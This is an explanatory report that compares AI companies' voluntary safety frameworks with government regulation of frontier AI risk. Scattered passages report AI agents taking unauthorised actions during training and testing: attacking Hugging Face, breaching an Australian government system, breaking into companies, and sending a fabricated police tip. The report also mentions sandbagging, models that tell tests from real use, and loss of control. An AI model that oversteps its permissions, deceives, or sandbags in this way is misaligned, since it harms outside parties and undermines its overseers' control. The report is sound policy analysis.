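# Voluntary company safety frameworks compared with government regulation of frontier AI risk

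## What are the two approaches, and what danger do they address?

Voluntary safety frameworks and government regulation are two approaches to limiting the harm that the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems could do. A safety framework is a policy that an AI company writes and publishes for itself. In it, the company names the dangerous abilities it tests its models for and the steps it will take if it finds them. Regulation comes from national governments, the European Union, and US states such as California and New York. Employees and researchers can also act, chiefly through whistleblowing and open letters. These belong with the company side because they don't require public authority.

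Both approaches are new. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), mandated by a 2023 summit of governments, reports that 12 companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Most risk management was still voluntary when it was written, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require some of these practices by law.

### What counts as a frontier model

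An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, the developer gradually adjusts these weights as the program processes text, images or other data. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and training one usually takes very large amounts of computing power. The main American developers of frontier models are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

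"Most capable" is hard to define in a statute, so legislators use the total computation that goes into training a model. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two numbers with a decimal point. California and New York set their threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and the European Union's heaviest duties start at a tenth of that, 10<sup>25</sup>. A processor performing a million billion operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach the state threshold, so developers run thousands of processors at once. These thresholds come from *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and codes by the Washington think tank CSIS. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI, whose estimates CSIS used, tracked three models above the state threshold and around fifteen between the two.

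The amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough measure of how dangerous it is. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier, stricter bill in 2024, he objected that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, or more so. The European AI Office can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the computation threshold.

Risk can also arise before a model is released. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release, for instance to write the company's software or to help develop the next model. Incidents have also occurred earlier, during training and testing. Some involved AI agents, which are models that work through a task by themselves using software tools. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of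 the security firm Mitiga counted roughly 30 accounts of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or evaluation, which four companies disclosed between July and October 2026. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. The writer sells security services and so has a stake in the subject, but the companies disclosed these incidents themselves. A rule that applies only at public release would come too late for harm of this kind.

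### The three dangers

Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass casualties or very large damage. According to CSIS, the California, New York and Illinois laws set the threshold at about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Companies and governments largely agree on three ways frontier models could lead to such harm.

One danger is misuse for weapons, especially biological and chemical weapons. A model that can guide a student through laboratory work might also guide someone who wants to make a pathogen. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing before release could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing such weapons. This is a weaker finding than a demonstration that the models do help, but it was enough for the companies to act.

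The danger of misuse for cyberattacks has more everyday evidence behind it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Anthropic's head of global affairs, said in a panel discussion that the abilities that let a model find and patch a software flaw also help an attacker exploit it (Rediff, *Why AI Models Need 'Extra Care' For Security And Sovereignty*, 2026). On 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models uncovered critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a British minister's statement to Parliament, cited government tests in which the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024.

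The third danger is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer, correct or shut down an AI system. This can occur without a human attacker. Narayan described a run of incidents over the summer of 2026, including cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's testing institute. Operators gave an agent a task, usually with rules or details about its environment, and left it to work for hours or days. The agent then took consequential actions that the operators had not intended. The best known of that summer's incidents is the July attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

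In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* of loss of control of AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption (Amodei, 2026). The Hugging Face attack had done little damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents with similar faults and greater abilities could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, costing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. This is one executive's forecast about an industry in which he competes, and he acknowledged that his company's warnings have drawn accusations of hype.

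On 29 November 2026, the directors of the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read from the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). The directors believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that on the current course AI abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They saw no reliable evidence that present safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. They were mainly concerned about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models, which in its full form happens without human involvement. They thought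 this prospect had come much closer in recent months.

The same dangers also appear outside these two statements. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes the risk policy that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026. The policy covers cyberattack, chemical and biological risk, loss of control and harmful manipulation of people. CSIS found that every US bill it examined covers mass-casualty weapons and cyberattack, and that most also cover loss of control. The European rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

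People can agree on the list of dangers and still disagree about how likely they are. President Donald Trump posted in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. The law firm Baker Botts observed in November, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), that no incident the leading companies had recently disclosed involved widespread deaths or damage above $1 billion. Both approaches therefore address a kind of event that has not yet happened, using evidence about smaller ones.

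### The instruments

The table lists six kinds of instrument. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before giving foreign countries or persons goods, software or access.

| Side | Instrument | What it consists of | Intended effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Safety frameworks | A published policy with tests, capability thresholds and promised responses | The company finds a dangerous ability early and adds safeguards or stops before anyone comes to harm |
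| Company | Whistleblowing | An insider reports a hidden danger or a broken promise to managers, officials or the press | People who can intervene learn what only insiders knew |
| Company | Open letters | Employees or researchers sign a public warning or demand | Public attention makes it costlier for companies and governments to do nothing |
| State | Controls on computing power | Export controls on advanced chips, and oversight of who uses them | Fewer actors can train a frontier model, and officials know better who they are |
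| State | Controls on energy | Permits, grid and tax rules, and local limits on data centres | Computing capacity grows more slowly, or only on conditions |
| State | Law and agencies acting on companies and their models | Duties to disclose, report incidents and undergo audits; government testing; powers to block a model | Outsiders check the company's work, and penalties make neglect expensive |

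Not all of these measures began as responses to catastrophic risk. In the November 2026 elections, American voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the bills in Congress that the law firm describes under the same heading deal with electricity costs, water and emissions, so any effect on AI risk would be a by-product. The motives for chip controls are also mixed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push in Congress that month for stricter controls, which grew out of a scandal over suspected Chinese intelligence links at the chipmaker Nvidia.

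### Where the two sides overlap

The two kinds of effort in the table overlap more than its columns suggest. Whistleblowing is the clearest example. An employee decides whether to speak, but it often takes a law to stop the employer from retaliating. Connecticut built its frontier AI law around internal channels for reporting risks and protections for whistleblowers, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the new American rules.

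Safety frameworks, too, are now partly required by law. California has required large developers to publish one since January 2026, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. Companies still write the frameworks themselves. CSIS describes a coevolution in which the same few companies, researchers and advocacy groups took part in drafting on both sides of the Atlantic. The American bills that matched existing industry practice passed, while the most demanding ones failed. Companies also influence legislators openly. By early November 2026, Anthropic had given members of Congress its own draft federal bill, which Baker Botts says would require large developers to test models, publish safety plans and accept outside reviews. The bill would also preempt some existing state rules, meaning that federal law would override them.

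Companies also make promises to governments. In June 2026 Trump signed an order encouraging developers to voluntarily give the government access to advanced models 30 days before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts, as Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports. CSIS notes that in the same month the government used an export-control directive to bar people who are not US citizens from two Anthropic models. Developers considering the voluntary arrangement therefore had an example of compulsion. In September AI company leaders signed voluntary commitments at the White House on internal evaluations, outside audits and board oversight, which TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'* summarises. Leading House Democrats have since asked five developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detection. No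 statute backs the request, but The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* points out that their party will be able to issue subpoenas from January 2027.

A company that has already bound itself can also press for regulation. In one essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work inside a company with employee-like access, and called on governments to require the other frontier companies to do the same.

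### Seven tests for comparing them

The labels "voluntary" and "compulsory" do not classify these cases well, so it is more useful to ask the same practical questions about each instrument. A restaurant kitchen illustrates these questions. The owner has a rule that cooks throw away cooked chicken after two hours at room temperature, and the city has a hygiene code and an inspector.

1. Who can act? Any cook can throw the chicken away on the spot, whereas the inspector needs a legal power and has to be there. Under Anthropic's draft bill, Baker Botts explains, only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a dangerous model, and it would have to ask a federal judge.

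2. Whom does the measure bind? The house rule covers one kitchen. The code covers every kitchen in the city and none in the next town.

3. What can the people who apply it see? The owner looks into the refrigerator daily and the inspector perhaps twice a year. Being inside does not guarantee a clear view, however. Anthropic took 72 days to detect that one of its models had sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, according to TechRadar, and Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

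4. How fast does it work? Chicken spoils in hours, so a monthly inspection cannot replace the cook's judgement. In AI the delay may lie in the telling: OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one of its agents had breached a government system there.

5. What follows a breach? The owner may dismiss a careless cook, or may let it pass on a busy night. The city can fine the restaurant or close it. 刘 raises this doubt about company frameworks in general: whether firms will keep their own safety promises once these conflict with commercial interests remains to be seen.

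6. Who can change it? The owner can rewrite the house rule before lunch, while the city council has to debate and vote. A slower procedure does not put a text beyond the reach of those it binds. New York's legislators dropped mandatory outside evaluation from their bill after what CSIS calls fierce opposition.

7. Who answers for mistakes? If the house rule is too lax, a guest falls ill and may sue. If the inspector closes a clean kitchen, the owner loses a week's takings and may have no one to claim them from. Both errors are possible with AI. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma: a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm.

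## How does a company safety framework work?

Like the kitchen owner's rule about cooked chicken, the core rules of a company safety framework set a condition and an action that follows once it is met. Holden Karnofsky calls these rules "if-then commitments" in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. His formula, which he used again three months later in Karnofsky (2024), is that if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the company will delay deployment if needed.

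METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a company safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic adopted one that September. OpenAI followed in December and acknowledges METR's proposal in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared them and identified nine common elements.

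| Element | What the policy contains | Policies with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Security of weights | Protection against theft of the model | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Limits on what users can get from the model | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When the company will withhold a model | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building one | 8 |
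| Full elicitation | Tests designed not to underestimate the model | 7 |
| Timing of tests | When and how often the company tests | 9 |
| Accountability | Oversight inside and outside the company | 12 |
| Updates | How the company revises the policy | 12 |

All twelve policies that METR reviewed include safeguards, oversight and a procedure for revision. But those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia have no capability thresholds, so they lack the usual condition in an if-then commitment. METR recorded only whether each element appears, so a vague sentence scores the same as a strict rule. Anthropic and Google have revised their policies since METR's review.

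### From a threat to a release

OpenAI's rules on biological weapons illustrate the usual sequence. The company first identifies a threat by describing how something a model can do could lead to mass harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harm that is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with earlier tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That threshold is far higher than those in the American state laws, so an event could count as a catastrophe in California and still be too small for this framework. OpenAI leaves lesser harms to its other safety work.

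The next component is the capability threshold. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical weapon than the tools available in 2021 did. It reaches the Critical level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it can make a biological weapon from start to finish without human intervention once connected to laboratory equipment.

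The company then tests the model to find the most that an attacker could get out of it. Testers therefore use a version that almost never refuses and give it the best available software tools. They start with automated tests, where a score fixed in advance signals that the model may have crossed a threshold. If the results are unclear, the company can order slower work, such as laboratory studies or trials by outside experts. OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound on the model's ability, because people may later find better ways to use the same model. A model may also do worse in a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging.

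Comparing the result with the threshold takes judgement. OpenAI staff report the scores to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which weighs them with everything else it knows. Google sets an "alert threshold" below the level it worries about, to leave a margin between rounds of tests. In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

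If the model has crossed a threshold, the company applies safeguards. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor conversations, and limit some functions to vetted users. A model might also cause harm without a malicious user, so the company can restrict its permissions, isolate it from the internet, and have a second AI system monitor it. The company also has to protect the model's weights, because someone who stole them could remove the refusals. Staff then estimate the remaining risk, and an executive decides whether to release the model. The company describes the tests and its reasoning publicly, usually in a "system card" released with the model.

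### Three companies' rules

The frameworks of the three best-known developers differ most in the last steps. The table uses version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July 2026; version 2 of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025; and version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April 2026. OpenAI applied the thresholds from version 2 in September 2026, and Google's laboratory, Google DeepMind, applies the Google framework.

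| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers with thresholds | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
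| Who can overrule | Board and trust must approve if the case rests largely on rivals' risks; otherwise the executives inform them | The board can reverse a decision | Not stated |
| If safeguards are not ready | Promises delay in two situations that depend on competitors | High: no release. Critical: development halts until OpenAI has specified safeguards | No outside release; development can continue if the weights are secure enough |

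OpenAI's written rules are the firmest. It cannot release a model at the High level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and at the Critical level the same standard applies during development. The internal check is weaker, because the company's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can decide without it, so only the board has authority over the chief executive. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival.

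In version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to pause and based its commitments on what a single company can promise. The policy now lists Anthropic's own plans separately from what the whole industry should do, which Anthropic aims for but won't commit to alone. Anthropic promises to delay a model that could automate AI research if the company has a clear lead over its competitors and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It makes a similar promise if all competitors near that level have strong safety measures and its own fall short. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

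Two new kinds of document accompany these promises. The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals for security, safeguards, policy and alignment, which means making models behave as their developers intend. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, points out that Anthropic expects a missed goal to reflect poorly on it but calls none of the goals a hard commitment. Risk Reports appear every three to six months. They cover all the company's public models and some internal ones, and must explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve them. When the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that competitors would create anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that appoints part of the board, must also approve. Anthropic has to commission an outside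 review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model able to automate AI research and its public version leaves out important information.

Google's framework has two tiers of threshold. Its Critical Capability Levels concern severe harm, and in April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels for significant but less severe harm. A model at the critical tier needs a "safety case", a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. If the danger is misuse, the safeguards on use apply only to outside release, and Google may keep using and developing the model internally. For models that could automate AI research or evade oversight, the safeguards also cover high-risk internal deployment. This matters because agents caused damage during training and testing in the summer of 2026.

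Even where the three companies address the same risk, they measure it differently. For AI that speeds up AI research, Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, plausibly caused by AI. In its example, if models normally gain a factor of 3 in computing power and a factor of 3 in efficiency each year, ordinary progress is 3 × 3 = 9 times a year. Doubling the rate means two years' progress in one, or 9 × 9 = 81 times. OpenAI's Critical level requires a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. One of Google's levels requires AI that can do the full work of any of its AI research teams at about the same cost. There are also alternative criteria, but "threshold not reached" doesn't mean the same thing at all three companies.

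### GPT-6 Astra

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. Until August 2026, OpenAI rated its strongest models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High.

On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for an upcoming model, Astra. The tests were only days old, and staff had reached the conclusion the night before. OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new, stricter security rules, and it monitored every use of the model as an agent, including during training and testing.

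Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The new monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it watched. Staff who could not dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes were to stop the activity. OpenAI said it slowed down because of both Astra's test results and the July attack on Hugging Face, so the slowdown can't be attributed to the threshold alone.

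OpenAI also announced that it would revise the framework, most of which dates to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In the April 2025 version, OpenAI had anticipated updating the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI classified Astra using the April 2025 thresholds.

OpenAI did so on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control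 of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

In the same document, OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for release. In the company's tests of jailbreaks, which are tricks to stop a model refusing requests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past Astra's own refusals, though filters and account monitoring provide further protection. OpenAI also ran tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack, giving each model the chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI ran the tests itself and wanted to release the model.

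OpenAI began the rollout on 3 September, AFP reported. Ordinary users got a restricted version, while the advanced cyber functions were to go first to a small group of testers and then to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might mistakenly block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The process took 25 days from first warning to classification. The threshold contributed to delay and expense in that time, but OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

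Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5, which it launched later in September, had reached the first of Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, but not the second, CB-2. CB-1 resembles OpenAI's High level and covers models that give significant help to people with basic technical training. At that level Anthropic maintains protections it calls ASL-3, which include filters on conversations, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security for the weights. CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do as much harm as Covid-19 or more. A model reaches CB-2 if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world who have the necessary expertise.

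A CB-2 finding would have had milder consequences than Astra's Critical rating. Anthropic would have extended its protections to more uses and advised policymakers on detecting such threats, but its plan for that threshold does not include a halt. None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy concerns cyberattack, so Astra's particular abilities would not have triggered one. A finding that a model has not crossed a threshold deserves at least as much scrutiny as a finding that it has, because the safeguards then stay as they are. Anthropic last rewrote the definition of CB-2 in May, four months before applying it to Opus 5.5.

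### Fast rules without numbers

The Astra case also supports the best argument for company frameworks, which is that the developer has the model months before anyone else. It can test versions that don't refuse harmful requests and act the day after a worrying result. Outsiders would need both access and expertise to do the same.

Companies can also correct a bad rule quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. An earlier revision extended the interval for thorough testing from three months to six, after staff found that the shorter deadline led to frequent tests at the expense of good ones. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky (2024) defends this approach by comparing early frameworks to a minimum viable product, a rough first version that a company releases to learn from it. He considers the approach perhaps the best hope of reducing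 most of the risk in time. The same freedom lets a company relax a rule that has become inconvenient, and readers can't always tell from the change log whether a revision did that or fixed a bad rule.

The frameworks have also served as a model for law. METR presents passages from California's statute and the European code of practice alongside the company policies, and both the statute and the code contain thresholds of the kind companies were already using. The law now shapes company documents too. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document that applies parts of its framework to the new legal duties (OpenAI, 2026).

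Critics' main objection is that most frameworks set no numerical limit on risk. By comparison, aircraft certification guidance in the United States and Europe allows a failure that would destroy the aircraft about once in a billion flight hours, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission works with a goal of at most one damaged reactor core in 10,000 years of operation. OpenAI's framework doesn't define "sufficiently minimize" numerically. It calls for a target for each safeguard's effectiveness but doesn't say what the target should be. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the clearer structure of the 2025 version but complains that it generally states no level of assurance for its safeguards, and so "isn't much of a commitment". Some companies do use numbers, and METR notes that xAI and the start-up Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores. These scores measure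 what a model can do rather than the likelihood of deaths, which a risk limit would cap.

A hypothetical calculation shows what a limit would involve. Suppose 100 capable groups a year try to use a model for a mass-casualty attack, the safeguards stop 99% of them, and 10% of the rest succeed. The expected number of attacks is 100 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1 a year, or one every ten years. If only one group a year tries, the expected rate falls to one attack every thousand years. Astra's refusal rate can at most help estimate the share of groups that the safeguards stop. Nobody has good data on how many groups would try or how many of the rest would succeed.

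In a passage METR quotes, Microsoft says it uses qualitative thresholds because they are flexible while the understanding of frontier AI risks is still developing. Google concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and it weighs safety against innovation when deciding how much protection is enough. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will then be needed, so it asks for a strong argument that the risk is contained. Karnofsky similarly says that practitioners shouldn't confuse these frameworks with the kind of risk management found in mature industries.

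The reply is convincing about the numbers, because a precise limit that nobody could calculate would give false comfort, and aviation regulators had decades of accidents to learn from. But without a number, the decision depends on who judges the argument, and in all three frameworks that is someone inside the company. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Its policy concludes that outside bodies should probably decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough.

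## Have companies kept their voluntary commitments?

Someone inside the company makes the final judgement, so anyone deciding how far to rely on a framework has to look at the company's record. Researchers have compared what AI companies promised with what the companies publish about their work. Companies faced a harder test in 2025 and 2026, when some commitments became difficult to keep.

### The White House commitments of 2023

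In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to attack their own models to find weaknesses, share information about risks, protect model weights, and report publicly on what their models can do. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence that the companies had kept these promises.

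The researchers broke the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point for an indicator if its own public documents, as they stood at the end of 2024, showed that it met it. Scoring 16 companies took 480 decisions. Two researchers made each decision separately and agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest.

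The average score was 53.3%, or 16 of the 30 indicators. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 76.7%, and Apple scored lowest at 13.3%. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories scored higher because the commitments suited their business better. Consistent with this, the start-up Inflection signed in July but scored only 36.7%, while the other six July signatories, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4%.

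Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of them published no evidence for any of the three indicators, and none met all three. The average is 17% in the paper's abstract and 22.9% in its results section, but the higher figure can't be right. The other five companies met at most two indicators each, so they earned at most 10 of 48 possible points, or 20.8%.

Companies scored highest on marking audio and images as AI-generated, with an average of 92.2%. Half of them made no audio or image models and got the points automatically, while the other half averaged 83.9%. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged to share non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models.

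### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies signed a further set of commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four joined later. They promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Peter Wildeford, a policy analyst who was in Paris, describes a rush of publications in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 all released frameworks around that time, and Google updated its own. Twelve of the twenty signatories had published one by December 2025. GovAI still counted twelve in March 2026, so more signatories seem to have published because of the deadline than in the year after it.

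A company can publish a framework and still commit to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve documents against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The researchers calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%.

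| Area | Median company | Best of the twelve on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |

The standard is demanding. Stelling and colleagues, who work at the research organisation SaferAI, acknowledge that low scores may be natural for such a young field, and one of them also led the earlier paper that supplied the criteria. But the gap between the two columns is harder to excuse, because at least one company has already made each of the stronger promises. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could improve now, without new science, by appointing a risk officer or involving their internal auditors. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described a post resembling an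 executive risk officer in any detail.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most scored near zero on searching for dangers outside the categories they had already listed. On loss of control, they tended to describe research directions instead of safeguards. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development. Compliance with such vague wording is almost meaningless, since a company can keep a promise to consider a pause without pausing.

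### What outsiders can and can't see

These studies assess what companies have documented. In the White House study, a zero means that the researchers found no public proof, but the companies had promised to publish evidence only under the commitment on public reporting. A company with an excellent programme against insider threats may have good reasons to keep it private and would then score zero. A company could also score points by describing a programme that it barely runs. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a single constructive step even if a company's other conduct conflicted with the commitment. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

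The scores also cannot show what the companies would have done without the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, for example six months after signing, what they did to meet each commitment and whether they changed anything because of it.

The best evidence that a framework changed a company's behaviour comes from an insider. Holden Karnofsky, whose 2024 papers explained if-then commitments, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and later led the rewriting of its policy. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good case that its models posed a low risk of helping with chemical or biological weapons. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says he believes Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without something very like the policy. He says researchers prioritised the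 necessary filters largely because of it, and that it gave busy people in many departments a shared reason to cooperate. Karnofsky helped invent these policies, so he isn't a neutral witness, but he also reports a mixed effect on security. He worries that a focus on protecting the weights drew effort away from more ordinary improvements, and he isn't sure the work on jailbreaks was worth the energy it took.

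The public can also learn late about what companies do in private. In September 2026, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test the previous May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Outside reviewers could shorten such delays. Anthropic promises to commission a roughly yearly review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, but the reviewers don't assess whether its decisions were right.

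A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. In May, the same month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic published its reasons for both changes. When Claude Opus 4 came out, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises.

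Anthropic is not unusual in this. Stelling and colleagues found that revisions had weakened some commitments without a clear justification. In 2018, after employees protested, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed that promise in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. Wildeford concludes that companies can withdraw from their commitments at any time with few immediate consequences. But he adds that a court judging negligence often looks at what similar companies do, so a practice most of the industry follows can gain some legal force.

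### Anthropic's removed pledge to pause

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or release a model able to cause a catastrophe until it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that pledge.

The pledge had always allowed exceptions. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy, in 2024, widened this exception to cover cases where another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The wider exception was in a footnote, and GovAI criticises Anthropic for leaving many people with the impression that the pledge was binding. Karnofsky agrees that Anthropic is responsible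 for that impression.

Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem, since the total risk from AI depends on every developer. If a careful company stops while others carry on, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic also wrote that this situation had not yet arisen, so it gave up the pledge in anticipation of it.

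The company gave another reason in its February announcement: the thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than expected. Anthropic's models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic thought that such uncertain evidence would do little to persuade other companies or governments to act.

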